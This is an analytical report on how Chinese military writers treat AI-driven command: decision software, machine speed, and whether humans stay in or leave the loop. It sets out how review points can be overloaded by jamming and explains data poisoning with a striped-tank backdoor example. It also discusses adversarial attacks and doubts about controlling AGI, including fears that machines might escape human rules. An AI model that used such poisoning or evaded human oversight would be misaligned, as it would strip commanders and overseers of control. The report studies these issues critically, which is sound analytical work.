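In the observation stage, the commander asks where the enemy tanks are and whether the only bridge will carry the brigade's armour. The software sends out drones and matches their reports with others. A May 2021 essay in PLA Daily compared this system to a body, with sensors for touch and an intelligence network for nerves. The network connects separate reports and checks them against one another. If a drone films tanks beside a village and a direction-finder places a battalion's radio in the same village, the software shows one tank battalion, the time of the last report and a confidence level. The commander can then ask for another look.

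**Orient.** The software interprets the reports, partly by guessing at what no sensor has seen. Chang Chih-wei (張志威), in an article on PLA wargaming for the Taiwanese navy's journal, attributes this ability to Chinese decision systems, including War Skull (戰顱) and Prophet (先知). He fears they could expose forces that Taiwan hides to preserve them, though he may overrate the software because he wants his navy to prepare. He recommends corrupting its data and deceiving it with tactical decoys. An essayist in PLA Daily acknowledged the weakness in May 2020, writing that algorithms trained on big data remain fragile when the data are poisoned.

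The brigade's map may therefore show a tank battalion where there are only inflatable tanks. The commander contributes knowledge that the system lacks, for instance that this enemy has used dummies twice in the past week. The commander tells the software to treat the sighting as doubtful, and the software recalculates.

**Decide.** The software combines four crossing points, five starting times, four ways of dividing the artillery and three feints, which makes 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 240 plans. It simulates each plan several hundred times against a model of the enemy and counts how often the brigade takes the junction and how many soldiers it loses. To rank the plans, it needs a rule for trading success against losses. A simple one is:

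score = chance of success (in per cent) − *c* × (expected casualties ÷ 100)

Here *c* is the number of percentage points of success that 100 casualties are worth. Four of the 240 plans might come out like this:

| Plan | Chance of success | Expected casualties | Score if *c* = 5 | Score if *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: over the bridge at once | 82% | 180 | 73 | 46 |
| B: over the bridge after an hour of shelling | 78% | 120 | 72 | 54 |
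| C: over the bridge with a feint upstream | 80% | 150 | 72.5 | 50 |
| D: through a ford upstream, under smoke | 66% | 40 | 64 | 58 |

The screen shows the commander the three best plans, and the commander picks one.

**Act.** The software breaks the chosen plan into tasks, sends them to the units and compares their progress with the timetable. It reports that the engineers are twenty minutes late, and the commander decides whether the lead companies should wait. The units' new positions are added to the battlefield picture, and the cycle begins again. Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao sensibly argued that precise timing is only useful if reconnaissance, decisions, movement, strikes and support fit together, so a commander should sometimes slow the tempo.

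### When the commander only picks

The commander in this example is in the loop by any ordinary definition, because nothing moves until the commander approves it. But how much the commander decides depends on what happened before the three plans appeared on the screen.

If *c* is 5, the screen shows plans A, B and C, which all use the bridge, and omits the ford. If *c* is 20, the ford ranks first. Among these four plans, the ford enters the top three once *c* exceeds about 11.4, where it overtakes plan A. The most important choice in the whole process is therefore the value of *c*. Under the model of hybrid intelligence, the commander makes that choice, because the commander is supposed to weigh the risk. If an engineer leaves a default value in the software, the engineer has made the choice instead. Zhu Xiaoqian's "best plans" are best only according to a rule like this one, which somebody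 has to write.

*作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, a PLA Daily essay of 3 December 2026 on how commanders should respond to algorithms, has the same problem. It assigns fast calculation, pattern recognition and the processing of masses of information to machines, and leaves people the understanding of complex situations, insight into the nature of war, value judgements and final responsibility. This is a reasonable list of strengths, but how many casualties a road junction is worth is a value judgement, and in the example it is part of the calculation, so a commander who never sees *c* is still responsible for a judgement that somebody else made.

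Having three options also protects the commander less than it seems to. Plans A, B and C all assume that the bridge is intact, so if the enemy has mined it, all three fail, however carefully the commander chooses. An essayist in PLA Daily described the general difficulty on 5 November 2026, in *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* ("A look into the uncertainty of intelligentized command"). The essayist wrote that better sensing, faster computation and more precise action have made the battlefield much more transparent, but have not removed uncertainty from command and have instead embedded it, less visibly, in every link of the chain.

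The river crossing shows how that can happen. Doubt about the tanks becomes a confidence level, doubt about the enemy's behaviour becomes a setting in the simulation, and the commander who reads "82%" sees neither. Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao likewise wrote that floods of information and fast-changing situations can create new kinds of fog, and that precise command is only relatively precise. They concluded that commanders must train to decide with incomplete information rather than wait for a perfect picture. That advice is sound, but it is harder to follow when the software makes an incomplete picture look complete.

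Time pressure narrows the choice further. With half an hour, the commander can ask why the ford is missing, change *c*, or sketch a plan of their own and have the software simulate it. With ninety seconds, they can realistically only accept or reject the top plan. An officer who has spent ten years picking from lists may also be unable to come up with a plan that isn't on them. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of command and control for the British foreign ministry that isn't specifically about China, warns that over-reliance on automated tools can weaken creativity and professional judgement. It recommends that personnel keep the skills to challenge what machines produce and to carry on when systems degrade.

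The hybrid model could still work. Designers could let the commander see and change *c*, and make the software show fundamentally different plans and state the assumption that would ruin each one if wrong. They could also require the commander to write down a plan before seeing the machine's. These measures take time, and saving time is the main reason for buying the software, so the speed argument matters a great deal for the commander's role.

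### The "digital chief of staff"

At least some PLA units work on software of this kind. A PLA Daily report of 19 July 2026, *“数智参谋”的算法升级了*, describes engineers in an unnamed unit's workshop upgrading the algorithms of a "digital staff officer" late at night, one of them with a kit bag still muddy from the training ground. This account in an official newspaper is good enough evidence that soldiers and engineers develop such tools close to the troops, but not that the tools give good advice.

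NUDT has tested an AI that acts as a "digital chief of staff" in simulated amphibious assaults, according to a summary by Alexander Ageev (Агеев) on the Russian military news site VPK.name. The system combines large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with live battlefield data. It filters out noise and identifies the critical information requirements on which the mission depends, to help commanders notice hidden threats. The university compared it with five officers with twelve years of service, and reported a 43 per cent gain in decision speed and more than 90 per cent accuracy under jamming.

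Press accounts disagree about what the 43 per cent measures, and Ageev's short text contains both versions. He writes that the AI decided 43 per cent faster than many experienced commanders, which would support handing decisions over to machines. He also writes that the AI sped up the OODA loop and so allowed human commanders to act 43 per cent faster than before, which would support the hybrid model.

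The second reading seems more likely, though Ageev gives too little detail to settle it. The 2023 *PLA Daily* essayist gave human staff officers the job of finding critical information requirements, and a chief of staff prepares decisions for a commander. Results for a system built for that purpose would naturally include how fast its users decide. "Accuracy" would then probably mean that the software picked out the right information in over 90 per cent of cases, which is useful but a much smaller achievement than choosing the right plan. Ageev calls the 90 per cent figure accuracy in one place and effectiveness in another.

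Even the speed figure is ambiguous. If officers used to need 100 minutes, "43 per cent faster" can mean that they now need 57 minutes (43 per cent less time) or about 70 (1.43 times as many decisions per hour). With only five officers, one person can also shift the result considerably. If four of them need 50 minutes and the fifth needs 100, the fifth raises the average from 50 to 60.

Ageev adds that, according to available information, the PLA is already introducing the system in battalion command. He names no source, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

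A better test would run the same landings with officers alone, with the AI alone and with officers using the AI. It would time the decisions and have independent judges score the plans. It would also record how often the officers changed or rejected the software's proposals. A 43 per cent gain in speed could come from officers understanding the battle sooner, or from commanders accepting the first plan on the screen without thinking of alternatives.

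## Do Chinese military writers expect machine speed to push humans out of the loop?

Many do, at least in fast tactical combat. They expect people to supervise machines instead of approving individual actions, and some think people may later stop supervising too. Few recommend that last step. Those who foresee it usually insist that people must keep final control, but they rarely explain how a person outside the loop would exercise it.

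### The argument from speed

The usual case has five steps, though a single author often gives only two or three of them.

1. AI shortens the OODA loop, because software collects reports, interprets them and drafts responses faster than a staff can.
2. The side with the slower loop loses.
3. Once machines do the other work, a person's approval is the slowest step left.
4. An army that wants to keep up therefore stops asking people to approve each action and has them supervise many actions at once.
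5. When supervision also becomes too slow, people write the rules beforehand and machines act within them.

The first two steps are claims about war, the third is a claim about what takes up the time, and the last two are choices. An army could also add officers, cut layers of approval or accept a slower pace in some fights, but authors who write about speed tend to present the change as something that just happens.

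### The singularity and its readers

The best-known version of the argument is Chen Hanghui's March 2016 article on the singularity. In Kania's paraphrase, commanders would no longer take part in every combat decision but would keep ultimate authority, which Kania equates with a human on the loop. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people would plan, administer and command. Chen's singularity thus ends at the fourth step.

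In June 2017, Kania wrote in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* that "there may be a point" at which a human in the loop becomes a liability. By November she thought there "inevitably will be contexts" in which this is so, and noted that air defence and ship-borne missile defence were already highly automated. Her later claim is more certain but narrower, since it concerns particular contexts and not war as a whole. Both are her own judgements about future war, though a reader could easily mistake them for reports of a Chinese view.

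Her view of the PLA also changed. In June she thought its command culture might make it more willing than other militaries to take people out of the loop, because senior officers who distrust their subordinates may prefer software. In November she still thought this possible but added that leaders who dislike delegating to people may also refuse to delegate to machines. She concluded that the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon. Both inferences start from the habit of "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥), so the habit alone doesn't show which is right. In skip-echelon command, a senior commander uses information networks to bypass intermediate headquarters and direct a small unit.

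Other Chinese authorities did not share Chen's emphasis. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, expected the highest form of future intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine. An unnamed Chinese defence industry expert, also cited in Kania's report, described successive versions of the OODA loop. In version 2.0, machines gather information and help with analysis and decisions, which makes the loop "flexible and automatic". Version 3.0, run by AI, was still to come.

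In the articles from 2017 to 2020 that Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed, the claims about speed became more extreme. Some authors expected AI to cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a ship's radar could not signal a launcher across the deck in that time. The nanosecond figure can only describe a single operation inside a chip, not a military decision.

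Some authors also connected speed with striking first. One called the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war, and another described autonomous weapons that lie in wait over a wide area and then attack by surprise. If the first salvo destroys an opponent's radars and command posts, the opponent never completes an OODA loop, however fast its software is. Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer that the PLA may seek a first-mover advantage over the United States. They base this on both the essays and the PLA's strategy of "active defence", which they say has a strong offensive component.

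Jia and Wang also expect AI to speed up the cycle, but they are less worried about the consequences. They argue that the change strengthens the great powers' conventional deterrence, leaves nuclear stability unaffected and helps preserve a fragile balance. The decentralized networks they expect would also be harder to destroy. If that is right, there is less reason to strike first, because a force that can survive a first strike has time to wait for a human decision. Much of the dispute about speed therefore depends on how well forces can survive an attack.

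### The essay of 12 November 2026

Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026) gave an unusually complete version of the argument in their *PLA Daily* article *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping the characteristics of the intelligentized evolution of operational systems"). An operational system (作战体系) here means an army's sensors, headquarters, weapons and support working as a whole.

They name three causes of the change: new technology, competition between the major powers, and military need. Their argument about speed, which falls under military need, is that manual processing is a bottleneck now that information networks deliver huge amounts of data in real time, so AI has to go into the OODA loop. They add that drone swarms are too unpredictable for forces that depend on arrangements made in advance, and that an army must answer intelligent technology with better intelligent technology.

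In a traditional army, orders travel down a tree of headquarters and reports travel back up. The essay's most original proposal is to shift the main work of command to designing rules in advance. A headquarters would set common rules of engagement, limits on what each unit may do and a logic for cooperation. Large numbers of "micro decision centres" (微决策中心) would then perceive, judge, decide and act by themselves under these rules. Sheng, Liang and Song expect the whole system to be highly coordinated, an "order within disorder", and both faster and harder to break than a tree.

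They then describe people moving from giving approval in the loop, to supervising and intervening on the loop, and possibly to being out of the loop, with machines adapting quickly on their own. People become the designers of the rules and the "final adjudicators" (最终裁决者).

In the Chinese text, approval in the loop is 逐级审批, "approval level by level", meaning that a request passes through several headquarters rather than going to one officer. Some of the delay the authors want to remove therefore comes from bureaucracy, and an army could remove that part by cutting headquarters out of the chain while still having a person approve each action.

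The second is a difference in verbs. The authors cautiously forecast that people "may" (可能) end up out of the loop, but they recommend shifting command into rules and giving decision authority to the nodes, which they call "necessary" (需要). A node that perceives, decides and acts by itself has a person on the loop at most, and if nobody is watching the node, people are out of the loop. The authors are therefore recommending something close to what they only cautiously predict.

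They expect the change to come in three stages:

| Stage | What changes | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling | AI goes into existing structures and improves parts of them | People test the systems and build trust in them |
| Restructuring | Organization becomes flatter, units mix domains, and decisions become partly autonomous | People share decisions with machines |
| Autonomous evolution | The system perceives, decides, cooperates and learns by itself | People constrain it with rules and supervise it |

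The entries on people in the first two stages are partly interpretation, because the authors discuss people mainly in the last stage. They give no dates and don't place the PLA in any stage. They also don't define the "critical point" in the use of AI that begins the second stage, so readers can't use the scheme to check whether the forecast is coming true.

The last stage is also hard to reconcile with the authors' sentence about the loop. They insist that it is "absolutely not" simple unmanning, and that a more autonomous system needs more human rules, supervision and intervention, but people who are out of the loop cannot supervise. The most sensible reading is that people would be out of the loop for individual shots but on the loop for the campaign, where they would still watch the system as a whole, change its rules and stop it if it goes wrong.

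### Do the safeguards fit the speed?

Sheng, Liang and Song warn that even developers can't fully see how an AI system reaches its decisions, so a commander might not notice a misjudgement in time, find the cause of a failure or establish who is responsible. They ask for verification throughout a system's life, stability tests that it must pass before use, and an architecture that lets people trace how it produced a plan. They also want human review points (人工审核节点) in the decision chain, and they want the system to stop automatically and hand the case to human judgement when its confidence is low.

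This last idea is sensible, and it keeps people for the cases where they are most useful. Whether it works depends on how many cases come back. The workload of the people at the review point is roughly

seconds of work per minute = *n* × *r* × *t*

where *n* is the number of decisions per minute, *r* the share that the system refers to a person and *t* the number of seconds a person needs for each. Suppose an air-defence network handles 40 tracks a minute, refers 5 per cent of them, and an officer needs 20 seconds for each. That makes 40 × 0.05 × 20 = 40 seconds of work in every minute, which one officer can just about manage. If the enemy then jams the radars and the share of doubtful tracks rises to 15 per cent, the work rises to 120 seconds a minute, and the queue grows from the first minute. (These figures are invented.) An opponent could therefore force the system back to human speed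 by making it unsure of itself. The engineers could lower the confidence threshold to shorten the queue, but then the system would act on doubtful tracks without asking.

Errors that the system makes confidently are worse because they never reach a review point. Sheng, Liang and Song warn that poisoned data can contaminate a model and that adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to fool an algorithm, can mislead its sensors. A good attack of either kind would produce a wrong answer with high confidence. The three writers propose countering this danger with a mesh of distributed units, functions that can move between platforms, and an AI-driven monitoring system that detects and isolates failures. This may help, but one algorithm would then be checking another, and people would depend on both.

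Their call for testing also conflicts with an earlier part of the essay. They argue that no fixed advantage lasts in intelligentized war, and that a system should learn offline in peacetime and keep learning online during the fighting. A model that changes in combat is no longer quite the model that passed the tests, and testing it more thoroughly takes time away from learning. Verification throughout the system's life might cover such changes in principle, but they don't explain how anyone would test an update between two attacks.

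They also call for clear final human control, international governance and red lines for military AI, because highly autonomous offensive weapons could lower the threshold for conflict and increase misjudgement. They don't explain what final control would mean during a fight. A final adjudicator who is out of the loop cannot judge a shot as it happens, so the judgement has to come either before the shot, through the rules, or after it.

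### Who should hold the authority to fire?

In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (January 2025), Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University consider the same problem in terms of deterrence. They expect AGI to give autonomous weapons enough speed and numerical advantage to make attack strong and defence difficult. They ask whether people can hand over the authority to fire, but leave the question open. They write that keeping it would greatly reduce the deterrent effect, while handing it over would let machines that have no relation to human life and death decide who lives and dies.

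The first half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks. Deterrence requires an enemy to believe that an attack will bring an unacceptable response, but the response doesn't have to be immediate. Nuclear powers have been able to keep the decision to fire with people for decades because enough of their weapons would survive a first strike. Requiring a human to authorize firing would greatly weaken deterrence only if an opponent could destroy the weapons while the human was still deciding. Some drones and launchers may be that exposed, but an army can reduce the risk by hiding, dispersing or protecting them.

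Rong and Hu are more convincing on the danger of speed. They argue that when attack has the advantage, the best defence becomes striking first, which creates a new security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe. In their view, AGI would reduce miscalculation by making fewer mistakes than people, but it could also make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles. Because it acts quickly and decisively and lacks empathy, it leaves states little room for manoeuvre. Some of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey saw the first strike as an opportunity, but Rong and Hu see it as a cause of war.

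Rong and Hu also doubt that machines will stay within the rules people design. The November 2026 essay by Sheng, Liang and Song assumes that they will, since it gives people the last word as designers of those rules. Rong and Hu cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has said that he knows of no case where something less intelligent controlled something more intelligent, and they ask whether people could control a powerful AGI at all. They answer that AI must remain subject to human control because someone might misuse it in a moment of passion, and because it learns from people and inherits their biases. These are reasons to want control, but they don't show that it would be possible. Rong and Hu seem aware of this, since they call the question "worthy of deep reflection" and move on.

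### Where seconds count

The third step of the speed argument, that human approval is the slowest part of the process, is easy to test with rough numbers. The table below compares a ship defending itself against a missile with a brigade preparing and carrying out an attack, before and after AI speeds up sensing and planning. The figures are invented, but their proportions are realistic enough for this test.

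| | Ship against a missile | Brigade attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 6 s, with AI 3 s | 60 min, with AI 40 min |
| Interpreting and planning | 10 s, with AI 1 s | 180 min, with AI 10 min |
| Human decision | 15 s | 20 min |
| Launch or movement | 4 s | 240 min |
| Total | 35 s, with AI 23 s | 500 min, with AI 310 min |
| Total with AI and no human decision | 8 s | 290 min |

Once AI does the rest, the officer on the ship accounts for 15 of the 23 seconds, so removing the officer cuts the cycle by 65 per cent. Removing the brigade commander saves 20 minutes out of 310, or about 6 per cent. The brigade's slowest step is movement, because soldiers still have to drive to the battle, and algorithms can't speed that up much. AI could even give the commander more time to decide. If the commander took 50 minutes instead of 20, the brigade would still be 160 minutes faster than it was without AI.

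If five headquarters each took 20 minutes to approve the attack, approvals would take 100 of the 390 minutes, a delay worth reducing. Sheng, Liang and Song's phrase "level by level" describes this delay. The remedy is to have only one headquarters approve the attack, which would still leave the decision to one person.

Even in missile defence, it is the number of incoming missiles, not speed alone, that makes it hard to keep an officer in the loop, as it did for the officer who had to approve launches against eight missiles one after another. One officer could approve a whole salvo in a single 15-second decision, but would have little chance of noticing that one of the tracks is a friendly aircraft. Air and missile defence is thus the strongest case for the Chinese argument, and armies elsewhere have automated it for the same reason.

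In jamming, radios and radars can change frequency many times a second, too fast for a person to choose each response. A wrong choice usually means a moment of lost reception rather than a death, so a commander can hand these decisions to a machine with less worry. Kania's industry expert had such fights in mind when he called "information agility" critical in air, electromagnetic and cyber operations. Swarms, like missile salvos, produce more small decisions than an operator can approve, although some of those decisions, such as keeping distance from a neighbouring drone, matter much less than others.

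The argument that machine speed will push humans out of the loop is weakest for campaign planning. Fuel, ships, roads and ammunition set the pace of a campaign, so a general can spend an evening thinking about a landing that takes weeks to prepare without causing it to fail. Iida found the same division across the literature, with PLA writers expecting machines to do most of the fighting and people to move from the front to the rear, where they would decide strategy and command campaigns.

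Li Minghai referred to AlphaGo's victory when he forecast that strategic decisions would be made without people. A writer who uses that victory to show that combat is becoming too fast for people confuses speed with judgment, because players in Go take turns and AlphaGo won by choosing better moves. The victory supports a different argument, that machines may one day judge better than commanders. That argument would apply to slow campaigns as much as to fast engagements, but it needs much stronger evidence than a win at Go, where the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board.

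### Do preset rules count as control?

The fifth step replaces approval with rules written in advance. There is a good case that this is still human control. Armies have long given soldiers rules of engagement before a battle, because a general cannot approve every shot. Someone writing a rule in peacetime has time to think, consult a lawyer and run simulations, but an officer with 15 seconds to decide does not. A rule can also limit a weapon to certain areas, times and kinds of target.

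Suppose a commander allows a ship's launchers, for the next two hours and within 40 kilometres, to fire at anything that flies towards the fleet below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres a second and without a friendly identification signal. The rule is careful, but a friendly jet that returns low and fast after a hit has knocked out its transponder meets every condition, and the launchers will shoot it down. A human gunner with the same rule might see the smoke and hesitate, but the launchers will apply the rule unless someone has planned for a damaged jet beforehand.

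Rules that are sensible for each machine can also produce a bad result together. For example, thirty launchers might share a rule that each may fire one interceptor at any hostile missile that no other launcher has claimed. When four missiles arrive, the network assigns four interceptors. If the enemy jams the network, no claims get through and all thirty launchers fire, though four interceptors would have been enough and no launcher has broken the rule. Sheng, Liang and Song count on coordinated behaviour to emerge from many nodes under common rules, but they also warn that with this design the failure of one node can spread through autonomous decisions until the whole system collapses.

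Preset rules therefore give humans control only if the people who write them can predict fairly well what the machines will do in the situations they are likely to meet. Somebody must also notice when the situation has moved outside what a rule covers and be able to withdraw the rule in time. The two-hour limit in the example partly meets the need for timely withdrawal, because the permission expires even if the ship loses contact with its launchers. The November 2026 essay provides for limits on authority but leaves out who may change the rules during a battle, how the change would reach disconnected nodes, and what a node should do in the meantime.

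How much control people have also depends on what goes into the rules. In Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample, two authors wanted people to deploy the forces, choose the targets, assign the missions and define success, after which weapons would scout, strike and assess the damage on their own. In another article, people would influence the weapons through software, data and goals. In that case, an engineer rather than a commander may have written the most important instruction, years before the war and without knowing who the enemy would be.

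Rules could also concentrate power, although their supporters describe them as a way to decentralize. A headquarters that writes one set of rules for thousands of nodes decides more about each node than a general decides about a battalion by telephoning it. Junior officers, who now interpret orders, would have less to do. This might appeal to a PLA with the skip-echelon habit Kania describes, because senior officers could delegate to machines without trusting their subordinates more.

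### Who predicts and who recommends

These authors mostly agree that tactical combat is speeding up. They differ more in what they want the PLA to do about it.

| Author | What they expect | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Hanghui, 2016, in Kania's paraphrase | People cannot keep pace and retain only ultimate authority | Kania reports no recommendation |
| Li Minghai, 2019 | Neural networks may take people out of the loop as they advance | People make the high-level decisions |
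| Yuan Yun and colleagues, 2019 | Tactical authority is already passing to machines | Give machines command authority in air defence and similar fights |
| Rong and Hu, 2025 | Autonomous weapons favour attack and first strikes | Keep AI under human control, with the firing question open |
| Sheng, Liang and Song, 2026 | People supervise, and may later leave the loop | Let nodes decide under preset rules, with review points and final human control |

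No author in the table recommends removing people from the loop altogether. The proposals that give machines the most autonomy cover fast defensive fights or actions within limits that people set.

Survey counts can hide the fact that the same writer may support both human control and full autonomy. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite six articles when discussing the shift to full autonomy, the minority view in their sample. Five of the six also appear in their notes for the majority view, for instance as sources for the claim that machines cannot match human creativity. The two camps are therefore largely the same people. An author can expect machines to take over in the long run and still want commanders in charge now, or can hold that humans are superior in strategy but not in air defence.

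The difference between forecast and advice is also less firm than the table makes it look. An officer who believes that the slower side loses has a reason to remove people before the enemy does, even if nobody has recommended it. The same reasoning circulates in the United States. *Humanity's Last Order*, published in Small Wars Journal in August 2026, argues that any military that insists on keeping people in or even on the loop will lose. This is blunter than anything Sheng, Liang and Song wrote three months later. They name rivalry between the major powers as a cause of intelligentization and write that each country wants to avoid a clear gap in capability. If officers on each side read the other side's forecasts as plans, both sides could give machines decisions that neither would have handed over alone.

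## What reasons do they give for keeping people in control?

Chinese military writers argue that people should stay in control because the software is unreliable, because only a person can judge a situation and answer for the result, and because the Communist Party must command whatever the PLA does. A single essay often mixes these arguments, but better software would weaken some more than others. An officer who wants a person to approve each strike because the software makes mistakes has little reason to insist once the mistakes become rare, while one who wants somebody to be answerable for each strike may go on insisting.

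### Unreliable machines

Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei set out most of the technical worries in a short essay on managing the risks of intelligentization, published in *PLA Daily* on 7 May 2020. They wrote that war is complex and changes quickly, so AI systems must be very adaptable. When several sides field such systems, the battlefield becomes even more complex, and the systems' conflicting assessments of it make accidents more likely. For example, even if neither program malfunctions, a ship's software might classify a patrol drone's turn as the start of an attack and switch on the ship's fire-control radar, which the drone's software might then classify as an attack.

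They added that reliability in war depends on more than good design, because armies routinely try to break into and sabotage each other's systems. One method is to poison the training data. For example, an enemy could slip a few hundred pictures of tanks with a white stripe on the turret into a training set, all labelled as trucks. The finished software could pass every test on ordinary tanks and then ignore a column of striped ones, whereas an officer watching the same video would see tanks. People and machines tend to make different mistakes, which is probably the best technical reason for keeping a person involved.

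Xu and Yang expect states to field systems they can't fully predict despite such risks, because no great power dares to fall behind. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. That description fits only if an unreliable weapon still gives its owner an advantage. For example, each side might score 3 if neither fields the weapon and 1 if both do. If fielding it alone scores 4 and leaves the other side with 0, each side fields it whatever the other does. If the weapon fails so often that fielding it alone scores only 2, each side does better by waiting, as long as it expects the other to wait too. This reason for restraint disappears as the weapon becomes more reliable.

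The two writers expect human supervision to weaken at every level from tactics to strategy, and they imagine a war in which AI picks out targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, as soon as the fighting starts. But they propose no remedy, such as a rule that would keep a commander in the decision.

Specialists raise similar doubts when they write for one another. Bresnick's CSET study of journal articles found obstacles that fall under about six headings. He notes that the US military also seems to struggle with network security, communications and trustworthy AI, while problems with data, sensors and testing may matter especially for the PLA. The left column of the table lists his findings, and the right column is this report's inference about what each would mean for the person in charge of a weapon.

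| Obstacle that the Chinese experts see | Consequence for the person in charge |
|---|---|
| Weak network and cyber security | An intruder could alter the software, so someone must be able to notice and switch it off |
| Communications that may fail in heavy fighting | A weapon that needs approval may never get it, which favours more autonomy |
| AI that is not trustworthy enough | Someone should check what it proposes |
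| Poor collection, management and analysis of military data | The software will meet situations outside its training, and someone has to recognize them |
| Difficulty in developing high-end sensors | A bad picture misleads the officer as well as the software, so approval adds little |
| Weak standards and testing | Nobody can tell when it is safe for the person to step back |

Technical shortcomings are a mixed argument for human control, because they can also lead a writer to call for better machines. An engineer who worries about jamming may well want the weapon to depend less on its operator. In April 2023 an essayist in PLA Daily listed low autonomy among the present weaknesses of uncrewed platforms, and called for machines that hold formation and avoid threats by themselves and carry out orders fairly independently.

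The experts in Bresnick's sample link untrustworthy AI to the outbreak or escalation of wars, civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces. They also worry that it would fight badly. Bresnick presents these concerns as a correction to some American accounts of Chinese thinking, and they do show that Chinese specialists see the dangers. But many articles in the wider set he read are also enthusiastic about AI, and they generally predict that it will gradually remove people from the battlefield. Most of the doubts seem to be about whether the technology is ready yet.

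A separate problem is that some troops can't use the equipment. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reported on an unusually blunt *PLA Daily* article of 18 May 2026, which said that people and equipment in some units still work together poorly, partly because the troops don't trust the systems. Some units had not studied how their new equipment works. Others treated it as "treasure" and stored it carefully instead of using it. The article named no units and gave no figures, so it's unclear how common the problem is.

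Such units would have a human in the loop in name only. Soldiers who don't understand a system can't tell its good proposals from its bad ones, and will probably accept or reject nearly all of them. But the author wasn't arguing for human control. The article's advice to commanders is to learn more science, use the equipment boldly and train in harsher conditions, so it treats the troops' distrust as a problem to fix. Bresnick's engineers might reply that some of the distrust is justified.

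The technical reason weakens as machines improve, as some invented figures show. A system examines 1,000 civilian and 100 military vehicles and proposes strikes to an officer, who stops 80 per cent of the wrong proposals but also rejects 10 genuine targets. If the software misidentifies 5 per cent of the civilian vehicles as military, it makes 50 wrong proposals, and the officer stops 40 of them. If better software cuts the error rate to 0.1 per cent, it makes one wrong proposal, and the officer spares less than one civilian vehicle on average but still rejects 10 genuine targets. A commander who kept the officer only to catch errors would drop the review at some error rate between those two.

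But the 0.1 per cent error rate is an average from tests. If the enemy found a way to make buses look like missile launchers, the error rate might suddenly jump to 20 per cent, and the officer would be useful again. The technical reason for keeping people in control therefore depends on how well the tests imitate an enemy who is trying to fool the machine, and Bresnick's experts think testing is one of the things the PLA does poorly.

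### Judgement and responsibility

An article in *PLA Daily* on 31 December 2024 gave reasons beyond reliability for keeping human commanders. The *South China Morning Post* reported on it, and The Star carried that report as *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a headline that attributes one newspaper article to the whole military. According to the report, the author argued that commanders respond to events as they unfold and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI stays within preset limits and is seldom original. The author also argued that AI lacks self-awareness and cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them, and that a person should make the final decision because nobody can see how AI reaches its conclusions.

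The argument that machines lack originality is the weakest. AlphaGo, whose victory set off much of the Chinese discussion, played moves that professional players found startlingly original. Lack of self-awareness is also a poor reason to keep a machine out of command, because AlphaGo won without being self-aware.

Chinese authors disagree about what would change if machines became self-aware. Li Minghai of the National Defense University made self-awareness the condition for letting machines make strategic decisions, so he sees its absence as temporary. Specialists at the Academy of Military Sciences warned in a 2019 journal article that self-aware machines could end up controlling or enslaving humanity. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022), a short review of PLA publications on the subject, summarizes their article.

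The December 2024 article sums up its preferred arrangement as "humans plan and AI executes", but this leaves the division of roles unclear. The article also has machines analyse data and suggest actions, which is part of planning. If "executes" includes firing, a weapon could choose when to fire and still fit the slogan, as long as a commander had planned the attack. The Star also reports the author's claim that even autonomous missile defence typically relies on human operators for final decisions. That may describe how crews use some systems, but, as Kania noted, such defences are already highly automated.

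Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang made a more careful argument for human judgement in May 2020, on the same page as Xu and Yang's essay. They were writing about the computer wargames that officers use to test plans. (Hu is probably the same Hu Jianwen who had helped to predict the "command brain" that January.) They argued that someone has to define every dimension of a problem before a computer can work on it, so computers cope badly with problems that don't fit a framework, while people calculate slowly but can adapt. They therefore wanted computers to handle movement and energy use, and people to handle command decisions and estimates of damage and to have more freedom to intervene during a game.

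Hu and Wang also pointed out that battles are so random that one simulated run, or the average of many, can differ widely from what happens, and that no improvement to the model removes this error. So the commander in the river-crossing example could not treat "82 per cent" as a forecast, even with excellent software. They thought wargames should help staff officers understand a problem, which gives people a role that better software wouldn't take away.

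Their historical evidence is less convincing. They argued that computer-centred wargames have become less effective, and that the most famous successes, in which they included the games for Pearl Harbor, Midway and the Blitzkrieg, came before computers. If they meant the Japanese navy's game before Midway, it is a poor example for their case, because human intervention seems to have made that game worse. In the usual account, an umpire overruled dice rolls that had sunk Japanese carriers, and weeks later the Americans sank four Japanese carriers in the real battle.

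In 2021 the official newspaper *PLA Daily* printed a debate, partly translated by Metcalf, on whether uncrewed forces would take the leading role in war. One contributor, Liang, expected uncrewed systems to eventually carry out nearly all combat, with very few human casualties. The other, Hong, replied that people would always design the systems, start the wars and command the operations, and that ethical principles can only work if people keep the "right to fire".

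Hong supported this by citing the civilians American drones had killed in Southwest Asia. But crews on the ground flew those drones and fired their missiles, so people already held the right to fire. The deaths are better evidence for another of Hong's points, that distance weakens moral restraint, which would apply equally to a remote operator who approves a machine's proposals.

Hong also wrote that more intelligent weapons need more high-level commanders. Li Jiyong had made a similar point in a 2020 essay on future infantry, calling it beyond doubt that people's leading role becomes more prominent as technology advances. This is partly true, since one commander with a thousand uncrewed vehicles can do more damage with a bad decision than one with ten tanks. But the argument applies only to the few large decisions at the top. It isn't a reason for a person to approve individual shots, and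 with a thousand vehicles there would be far more shots to approve.

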